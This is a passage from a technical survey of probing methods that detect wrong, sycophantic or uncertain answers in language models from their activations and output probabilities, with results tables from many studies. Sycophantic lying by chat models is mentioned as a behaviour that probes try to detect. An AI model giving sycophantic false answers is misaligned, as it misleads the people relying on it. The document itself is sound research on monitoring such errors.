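The gap between sycophantic lying and the other types is smaller in base models than in chat models. Ying and colleagues repeated the transfer test on base models, training probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions were also more similar in the base models.

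This suggests that further training moves sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in activation space. Ying and colleagues propose that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish the cause, because chat training alters many things at once, and the new behaviour might just as easily have caused the shift in geometry. The shift also depends on how the probe is trained. In two Qwen 2.5 models, the directions moved apart only when logistic regression penalised large weights much more heavily than in the main experiments. Even in the base models, 0.74 is a weak result, so a probe needs sycophantic examples to detect sycophantic lies reliably.

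### Steering with general and specific directions

In the Llama-3.1-8B steering experiment, most specific directions helped slightly and the general one hurt slightly. For each of 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the model's preference between the two. The average effects, +0.05 and −0.07, are differences in log-probability, so steering raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% or lowered it by about 7%.

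Steering mostly affected questions the model already got right. Where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Where it favoured the wrong answer, neither had much effect. Steering therefore reinforced knowledge the model was already using and rarely corrected a mistake. The specific directions helped mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely but raised the wrong one more.

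The test is biased as evidence that only the specific directions drive the output, because its questions are factual, as were most of the domains that supplied those directions. The direction fitted to sycophancy alone also did more harm than the general direction, which was fitted partly to sycophantic examples. Steering with a general direction fitted only to the factual domains would show whether the harm comes from generality or from the sycophantic component.

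## Errors in the model's own answers

A correctness probe classifies on-policy answers, meaning answers that the model under study wrote itself. To build one, a researcher grades the model's answers and trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the activation at or near the last token of each answer.

When a model processes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in someone else's text, its activations may represent the sentence as false. But when the model itself answers "Sydney", it often does not represent that answer as false, so even a perfect detector of the model's beliefs would miss the error. A correctness probe has to rely on other signals, such as signs of guessing, a partly formed right answer that the model did not output, or the difficulty of the question.

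### Transfer between question-answering tasks

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes to detect hallucinations in some text-generation tasks and found that they generalised poorly to others. It suggested that the probes might have learned task-specific confounders, in which case training on many more tasks could help, or that there might be no consistent hallucination signal to find.

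In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) extended the test to ten datasets and read the activations at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Canberra" within a longer sentence. Their probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, and mostly failed elsewhere. Even the successful transfer largely disappeared when they subtracted the score of a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness, each tied to a skill.

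Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation. They used seven datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA ask about general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD cover general topics and include a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K contains longer mathematical word problems. The main probes used last-layer activations from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar at an earlier layer, one token earlier, and in two other models.

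Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, but transfer to or from biology and mathematics was poor. Cosine similarities between the probes followed the same pattern, at above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ but below 0.5 for most other pairs. Azizian and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the low similarities, but a correlation of 0.59 between similarity and transfer can't establish causation.

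They also trained sparse probes, replacing the penalty on squared weights with λ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sets many weights to exactly zero, and it did not reduce accuracy. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the entries they used, though the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%. This result is weaker than it looks, because when several entries carry the same information, the penalty keeps only some of them, more or less arbitrarily. Training two sparse probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the direction is shared.

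In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. Such clusters, like the shifted activations in the three-number example, can explain why a threshold fails on a new task, but they can't explain why the direction fails.

### Can the other tasks supply the missing direction?

As already noted, a probe trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh. The right direction might still have been some combination of the other six that pooled training didn't find. Azizian and colleagues tested this by restricting the probe for the seventh task to a weighted sum of the other six probes,

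w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

and fitting the six coefficients on labelled examples from the seventh task itself. The restricted probe still did worse than one trained freely on the same examples, so at least part of the target direction lies outside the span of the others. The test doesn't show that all of it does. A direction that was half shared and half specific to the task would also fail. Six random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would capture only about 4% of the length of an unrelated one (√(6/3584) ≈ 0.04), so a restricted probe that clearly beat chance would be a sign of some sharing.

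A more flexible detector didn't help either. Azizian and colleagues used six tasks to train a mixture of sixteen small neural networks and a gate that chooses among the networks for each input. On the seventh task, the mixture did about as well as a linear probe trained on the same data, so the simplicity of linear probes is probably not the obstacle.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more favourable result for joint training. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on the hallucination dataset HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. But fitting the probe on more than one dataset raised transfer to science and commonsense questions by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models. Together with the gains Liu and colleagues obtained from 41 datasets, this suggests that the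 choice and variety of training tasks matter, and that joint training might still work with more tasks even though it failed with six.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to make an unreliable probe safe with a more cautious threshold. They chose it by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits the rate of a chosen error, provided new cases resemble those examples. They aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers as correct on the left-out task.

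| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted (mean) | Wrong answers accepted (80th percentile) | Right answers accepted (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the last method stayed below the limit at the 80th percentile, and it did so by rejecting three-quarters of the right answers.

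### Directions from supplied answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, studied a case that falls between judging statements and judging the model's own answers. They gave five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a question followed by a candidate answer from a multiple-choice test. For each of about fifty questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. They did this for ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of the MMLU exam collection, and TruthfulQA.

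The highest cosines between directions were 0.31 (ARC and MMLU in Qwen-2.5-7B) and 0.30 (ARC and TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B). In Llama-3.1-8B the highest was 0.10. Armstrong and colleagues then used the ARC direction to choose answers on other tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
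|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent factual correctness, plausibility and truthfulness in nearly independent subspaces. But their transfer results make it hard to interpret low cosine similarity between directions as evidence of independence. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, yet using the ARC direction raised the MMLU biology score by 20 points, while using the MMLU biology direction did not raise it at all. A direction from science questions also improved results on world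 history.

Sampling noise accounts for part of the low cosines. Armstrong and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the length of the average difference divided by the typical spread of one entry across examples. If activations have d entries, two independent estimates of exactly the same direction, each from N examples, would have an expected cosine of at most about

1 − d / (N · SNR²)

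With N = 50, the ceiling on the cosine is 0.68 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, if the SNR is similar for every dataset. Llama's estimates are noisier and its cosines are lower, so some of the apparent difference between model families may be noise. But the measured cosines are well below these ceilings, so there may also be a real difference between tasks. The large gains on TruthfulQA could also come from regularities in how its wrong answers are worded.

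The ARC direction failed on answers the models generated. When it was used to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to format, because ARC answers are short phrases and the generated ones were often full sentences. The direction may also depend on the model finding some answers implausible, which would help little when the model generated all five candidates itself.

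### Correctness or the model's own verdict

A correctness probe that transfers might be tracking whether the model would endorse its answer, since models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two using mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, kept one right and one wrong answer, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each was correct. Only answers with a confident verdict stayed in the analysis. This gives four groups: right and endorsed (A), right and rejected (B), wrong and endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). With μ for the average activation of a group, the two directions are

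judgement: ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness: ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The activations come from the end of the answer, before the request for a verdict. Lu tested both directions on groups B and C, where correctness and judgement do not match.

The judgement direction transferred both ways between mathematics and films in every model, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction was below chance every time, at 0.17 to 0.44. Every right answer in groups B and C is a rejected one, so even a small remnant of self-judgement in the correctness direction pushes its score below 0.5. The low scores therefore don't mean that models encode correctness backwards. The correctness direction was also below chance within its own domain in seven of eight cases, so the problem isn't mainly one of transfer.

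In all eight transfer tests, a difference-of-means probe fitted only to correctness labels likewise ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. Lu deliberately chose a sample with many confident misjudgements, so it can't show how common they are. The results do show that a probe may transfer well on average because it tracks whether the model endorses its answer. Such a probe would miss errors in the answers that the model endorses.

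### From bare sums to reasoning steps

Arithmetic offers a more direct way to detect an error, because a probe can look for the right answer and the model's answer separately. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and read the activation at the equals sign. They tried to recover the first digit of the model's upcoming answer and the first digit of the true sum. A probe that read the digit as a position along a line failed. One that read it as an angle worked well in late layers:

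θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π

Probes recovered both digits with about 90% accuracy. Error detectors that flag a disagreement between the two readings, and a small neural network trained to predict errors directly, were mostly more than 90% accurate. The probes probably did not do the addition themselves, because the digits of the two operands were already readable at layer 5, while the sum became readable only much later. Sun and colleagues think the probes instead refine partial information about the result that the model has computed.

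They next applied the detectors, without retraining, to reasoning steps from GSM8K problems. Accuracy reached about 85%, close to that of detectors trained on those steps. This is good evidence that the detectors transfer from an isolated sum to the same operation inside a word problem. The test was narrow, though, because the problems involved only addition, the model wrote each step in the form "a+b=c", and the detectors read the same equals sign in both settings. The transfer may also depend on a shared code for numbers rather than a general representation of error.

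### Is the error signal diagnostic or causal?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to distinguish right from wrong solutions, using complete solutions to 100 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. On separate problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. Across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, cross-validated scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. The 3B model's stated confidence differed little between right and wrong solutions, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right ones and 4.55 for wrong ones. After the first reasoning step, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step.

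Yuan and colleagues' own control suggests that much of this signal reflects the difficulty of the problem, although they interpret it as hidden awareness of errors. They sampled several solutions to each problem and compared the right and wrong ones. In the 3B model, wrong solutions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than right solutions to the same problem. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.95 across problems.

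Unfinished solutions may also have raised the probe's AUROC. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest AUROC but solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 3B model. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning, so some "wrong" solutions may have been cut off, which a probe on the last token could easily detect.

Probes trained on MATH transferred weakly to ARC-Challenge, scoring 0.54 in the 3B model and 0.55 in the 7B model. Probes trained on ARC scored 0.63 and 0.65 in cross-validation, but 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out questions. In the 3B model, the MATH probe therefore did no worse than the ARC probe did on held-out questions, and only the 7B result shows a clear loss from changing domain.

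Four attempts to use the signal to improve answers also failed:

- Steering away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, with no consistent benefit.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score among twelve gave 62% accuracy in the 3B model, compared with 75% for a majority vote and 88% for a perfect choice.
- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only the answers known to be wrong gained 1 point.
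- Blending in activations from a right solution, in equal parts, reduced the 3B model's accuracy on selected problems from 65% to 0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. Only the steering experiment bears closely on that claim. The blend disrupted the whole computation, so it reveals little about one direction. The signal's failure to choose among solutions is expected if it detects hard problems, since all twelve candidates answer the same problem. On a small set of problems, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This may be due to chance, but it is some evidence of a causal role, so "not shown to be causal" is a safer conclusion.

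### Injected errors and the failing step

Detecting a mistake in the reasoning is a very different task from predicting a wrong final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in earlier steps of arithmetic problems and let models continue from there. The errors were of five types, including off-by-one results, wrong units and values ten times too large. A probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. When one type of error was left out of the probe's training data, the AUROC on that type stayed above 0.91.

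The probe transferred to an unseen type of error, which suggests that it learned more than the signs of particular errors. But most of the signal appeared after a single layer, where AUROC rose by 0.38 to 0.41. That is surprisingly early for checking a calculation, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth in simple arithmetic was barely readable a third of the way through a model. Some cue shared by the planted errors may therefore contribute. The model was also given the corrupted steps as text, so the result is closer to judging a statement than to detecting the model's own mistake.

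Among corrupted problems, the same probe's score didn't predict which ones the model would fail but would have solved without the planted error (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues had trained the probe to detect corruption, and one trained to predict final failure might do better. The models also solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, so few cases could show a failure caused by the planted error.

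Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a model's own reasoning goes irretrievably wrong. They sampled several continuations from points along each solution by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. If V_t is the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer, the failing step is the first t for which

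max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T) ≤ 0.1

Some solutions meet this condition before the reasoning starts, because the problem is too hard for the model. Others never meet it, so a new attempt from any point in the solution might succeed.

The failing step usually comes late, at a median of 70 to 75% of the way through the solution, so a rule that uses only the solution's length is a strong baseline. In the 4B model, a probe trained to locate the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes did beat it under one of two training schemes, so the activations seem to hold some information beyond length. In the 8B model, the one probe tested was worse than the rule in all five runs. These results may understate what probes can do, because the labels are noisy, with each estimate of V_t based on only 4 to 16 continuations, and because the stored activation for the final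 step came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

Predicting whether the final answer was right worked better, with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. In the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the wrong solutions with a failing step partway through as probably correct, but only 47% of those that another attempt might have fixed. A probe with different labels and training ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the activations alone don't determine which errors a detector will miss.

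### Similar computation, difficulty or format?

The clusters that Azizian and colleagues found suggest that tasks share an error signal when they require similar computation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) supports a weaker version of this idea. It reports results for probes trained to separate "recovering" states from failed ones during reasoning on 25 tasks. In each of two models, transfer was above chance for 587 of 600 task pairs. Average AUROC was 0.71 and 0.67 within a type of reasoning, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 across types. Probes trained on arithmetic reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types. Most of these tasks therefore seem to share a weak signal, and transfer is modestly better between similar tasks.

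Similarity doesn't always predict transfer, though. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an error-detection probe trained on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.59 on MNLI. Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets and measured how far they beat always guessing the more common label. Probes on a Llama model kept 81% of this margin after transfer, while those on Gemma and Qwen models kept none.

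Difficulty could produce the same clusters even if the model had no representation of error. Hard trivia questions concern obscure facts, while hard mathematics problems have many steps, so a probe that detects obscurity would work across trivia datasets and fail on mathematics. Lu's results suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because the judgement direction still transferred between mathematics and films after controls that compared answers to the same question.

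Answer format is harder to rule out. The trivia datasets all require short factual answers and the mathematics datasets require numbers, so format varies along with computation. The arithmetic probes transferred where the format stayed fixed, and the ARC direction failed when the answers changed from short phrases to sentences. A pooled probe like that of Ying and colleagues wouldn't rule out format, since it could combine a separate cue for each one. A cleaner test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, keep the format fixed, and change only the computation needed to reach the answer.

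## Uncertainty about an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are on the same scale for trivia, algebra and code, so they might reveal unreliable answers in any domain, even if the activations associated with wrong answers differ from task to task. Several recent studies build detectors from activations, output probabilities or both, and test them across domains.

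### Three meanings of uncertainty

Researchers use "uncertainty" for at least three quantities, which can disagree about the same question.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, before answering, the chance that they would answer correctly, and called this chance P(IK), for "I know". The predictions partly carried over from trivia to new tasks such as arithmetic and code, but the probabilities on those tasks were often too high or too low.

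Semantic entropy instead measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In its simplest form, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and says Sydney five times, Canberra four times and Melbourne once. Its semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.94. If it says Canberra all ten times in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy is 0, whereas an entropy computed over the exact wordings would be ln 10, about 2.3. The semantic entropy is also 0 if the model says Sydney all ten times, so this measure misses confident errors by design.

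Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained linear probes, without reference answers, to predict from the activations of a single answer whether its semantic entropy was high or low. On new question-answering datasets, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, plausibly because semantic entropy depends only on the model's behaviour, while correctness also depends on the facts and the grading. All the datasets contained factual questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether the probes transfer to mathematics or code.

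Finally, a model can state its confidence in words, for example "90%". In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked five open models to do this before and after answering, and trained linear probes on the activations at the same two points to predict whether the answer was right. After the answer, the best probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. Stated confidence therefore leaves out some information that the activations contain. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples from the same domain and the models were given none.

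Despite their name, most "uncertainty probes" predict whether an answer is correct, like the probes that Azizian and colleagues studied. The main differences are that uncertainty probes often use inputs besides activations, and that researchers also check whether their scores work as probabilities.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

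ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers a confidence of 0.6, of which 14 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.25, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19.

Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A detector that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The opposite failure is common when a probe moves to a new domain. A logistic probe turns its score into a probability with

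p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

A shift in the activations can make a fixed threshold fail, and it also distorts these probabilities. If every score rises by 3, an answer that should get 50% gets 95%, even though the ranking of answers stays the same. A high calibration error after transfer therefore doesn't show that the direction has failed.

### Nineteen kinds of input on seven datasets

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, ran the most systematic comparison of probe inputs. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of feature to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Some features are raw activations, and others summarise the activations, the output probabilities or the attention weights (how much each token draws on earlier ones). The seven datasets cover short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice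 (CommonsenseQA and ARC).

The most important summary feature, called Internal Variance, consists of three numbers. Two of them describe how much the activations differ from layer to layer. One of these, circular variance, is computed by scaling each layer's average activation to length 1, averaging the results across layers, and subtracting the length of that average from 1. It is 0 if the activations of all layers point in the same direction and approaches 1 as their directions scatter. The third number is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer.

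The table gives AUROCs for seven of the features. The first column of results averages over five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, while the transfer results are for Qwen3-8B only.

| Feature | Source | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation over tokens and layers | Activations | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activation at the last token and layer | Activations | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
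| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | Attention | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | Output | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Highest token probability | Output | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Entropy | Output | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Internal Variance | Activations and output | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Activations and attention do best on the dataset the training examples came from, and almost as well on another dataset in the same format. They lose most of their advantage when the format changes. The average activation scores 0.07 higher than Internal Variance within a dataset and 0.11 lower across formats.

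Srey and colleagues conclude that structured probability and dispersion features are more robust under transfer. Their results clearly support this for Internal Variance, but much less for output probabilities alone. The score from the ten highest token probabilities falls by about 0.17, almost as much as the score from the average activation, and ends up lower. The score from the single highest probability is stable mainly because it was already low before transfer.

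Entropy alone scores below chance (0.5) after transfer. A linear probe on a single number can do little more than learn whether high values mean "right" or "wrong", and what it learned on one dataset was often wrong for the next. Srey and colleagues describe the same instability for the two dispersion measures. One of them even scored higher across formats (0.66) than on its own dataset (0.53), which they attribute to the signs agreeing by chance, not to any benefit from the shift. None of the three numbers in Internal Variance scores above 0.59 on its own within a dataset, so the strength of Internal Variance apparently comes from combining them.

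With Gemma-3-12B, activations and attention again lost much of their lead, but the ranking of the other features changed considerably. No single feature was best in both models.

More complex probes didn't help overall. Srey and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and with a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the feature values. Both improved results for some weak features within a dataset but added little for the strong ones, and they generally did worse under transfer. The mixture of networks that Azizian and colleagues tried didn't help either.

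On two multiple-choice datasets, asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before its answer generally made errors harder to detect, although accuracy did not fall. Longer reasoning made errors somewhat easier to detect again.

### From benchmarks to open-ended text

The same study also tested whether probes trained on all seven datasets can find errors in ordinary prose. Three models wrote about 500 subjects, including people, books, cities and inventions. A language model split each text into single factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. The table gives the average AUROC over eight kinds of text.

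| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last activation, trained on the benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on the last activation, trained on 256 claims from biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Probe on Internal Variance, trained on the benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples, no training | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

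Srey and colleagues describe the benchmark-trained probes as a useful starting point when no labels exist for the new domain. But plain token entropy does just as well without labels or training. When high entropy was treated as a sign of error, its AUROC was above 0.5 for every kind of text in all three models. The entropy probes on the benchmarks, by contrast, had to learn from data whether high or low entropy indicated error.

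Activation probes performed worse even after a small change. In Qwen3-8B, the probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on claims from the same set, where the prompt asked for "a paragraph bio", but 0.65 on a second set of people, where the prompt asked for "a bio". The judge also had reference texts for the first set but relied on its own knowledge for the second, so part of the drop may come from a change in what counted as true.

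The probes also worked when a different model supplied the features. Srey and colleagues passed text written by Qwen3-8B through the smaller Qwen3-4B and used the smaller model's Internal Variance, with a probe trained on that model's own benchmark answers. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.68 using Qwen3-8B's features. This could help monitor models whose activations are not accessible. It also suggests that much of the signal is not specific to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. For example, a claim about an obscure person may raise the entropy of any model that processes it.

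### Adding output probabilities to activations

If activations carry task-specific information and output probabilities carry more general information, a probe that uses both should transfer better. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Ha and Vo trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on the 4,096 numbers in a middle-layer activation, then added four or five "data-agnostic" features computed from the output probabilities. The datasets covered factual knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense.

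The extra features raised accuracy in 33 of 36 transfer tests. The gains were largest for short answers. When Ha and Vo trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD with Llama 2, accuracy rose from 60% to 71% and AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79. For multiple-choice questions, most gains were below three percentage points. All three exceptions involved SWAG, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene.

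Ha and Vo then kept only the 300 activation entries that correlated most strongly with correctness, expecting the output features to help more when the detector had fewer activation entries to use. In 24 of the 36 tests, the benefit was largest with the fewest entries and smallest with five full layers. In the other 12, the random forest often gave the output features little weight. For Llama 2 on SWAG, the output features were not among the most influential in any setup. Training a detector on one dataset does not favor features that transfer, since an activation entry that works only on that dataset lowers training error just as well.

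This experiment provides limited evidence about a common scale for two reasons. First, the output features come from the probabilities of options A to D for multiple choice, but from all the tokens of the answer for short-answer questions. Ha and Vo therefore tested transfer between skills but not between formats, where Srey and colleagues found the largest losses. Second, the short-answer labels came from ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap with the reference answer. When Srey and colleagues checked this kind of label against a human grader, agreement was 85% on TriviaQA but only 55% on SciQ.

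### Confidence across domains and in code

Kale, whose probes used only activations, directly tested for a universal confidence signal. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the answer, then trained a second probe to predict the first one's confidence from activations before the answer. On factual questions, this raised the AUROC of the pre-answer prediction from 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the post-answer probe.

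With 500 training examples, the early predictor had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.19 on new questions from its own dataset and 0.27 on another dataset from the same domain. The ECE rose to 0.56 when Kale trained the predictor on one domain and tested it on another, using factual recall, logic and mathematics. This cross-domain ECE stayed between 0.56 and 0.63 across all training sizes, and ordinary early probes did no better. Kale concludes that the models do not seem to have a single representation of confidence that covers all three domains.

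The calibration failure is severe. Kale capped right and wrong answers at 65% of each dataset, so a detector that always reported 50% would have an ECE of at most 0.15. To reach an ECE of 0.6, a probe has to give most answers a confidence near 0 or 1 and be wrong more often than right. But a uniform shift in the activations could cause this as easily as a change of direction. Kale reports only ECE for these tests, so they show that the probabilities don't transfer, but not whether the ranking does.

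Results for code are more favourable. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on the activations of four models, without output probabilities, to predict whether a generated program would pass its tests. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. On LiveCodeBench, probes trained on the same benchmark had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and those trained on BigCodeBench's short instructions had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82. On BigCodeBench, probes trained on the same benchmark scored 0.64 to 0.73, and those trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.65. The transferred probes therefore kept between half and four-fifths of the same-benchmark probes' margin above chance.

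Klassert also left out one BigCodeBench programming domain at a time, such as cryptography or networking. The average loss over seven domains was at most 0.022 in any model. Both sets of results are slightly optimistic because they use the best of six token positions for each test. They still fit the pattern in Srey and colleagues' data, since every answer was a Python program and only the subject or type of problem changed.

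### Do output probabilities provide a common scale?

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) is the cleanest test of output probabilities alone, as it used no activations. It studied agents, systems in which a model works through a task in several steps and can use tools. It computed 48 features from the log-probabilities of the tokens an agent wrote, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and how it looked at the first and last steps. A logistic regression then estimated the probability of success from these features. The table compares detectors trained on another dataset with detectors trained on the target dataset.

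| Training → test | AUROC, moved | AUROC, trained on target | ECE, moved | ECE, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
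| MMLU-Pro → HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |

In four of the five cases, the moved detector ranks successes and failures about as well as one trained on the target. The difference between ranking and calibration is clearest in the last row, where moving the detector from MMLU-Pro to HLE doesn't reduce AUROC, but its probabilities are off by 50 percentage points on average. This is probably because agents fail far more often on HLE, so the same pattern of token probabilities goes with a much lower chance of success.

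Training on a mixture of tasks reduced this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on seven pooled datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tool use. It was better calibrated than a detector trained on GAIA itself (ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142) but had a lower AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686). The average token probability of the last step, used without training, had an ECE of 0.382.

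Output probabilities thus seem to provide a limited common scale. On open-ended text and in most of the agent tests, lower probability went with more errors across many subjects, but the probability that corresponded to a given risk of error depended on the task. Where that is the only problem, a small labelled sample from the new domain should be enough to correct it, because the correction needs only one or two numbers, whereas a probe whose direction doesn't transfer needs a new set of weights.

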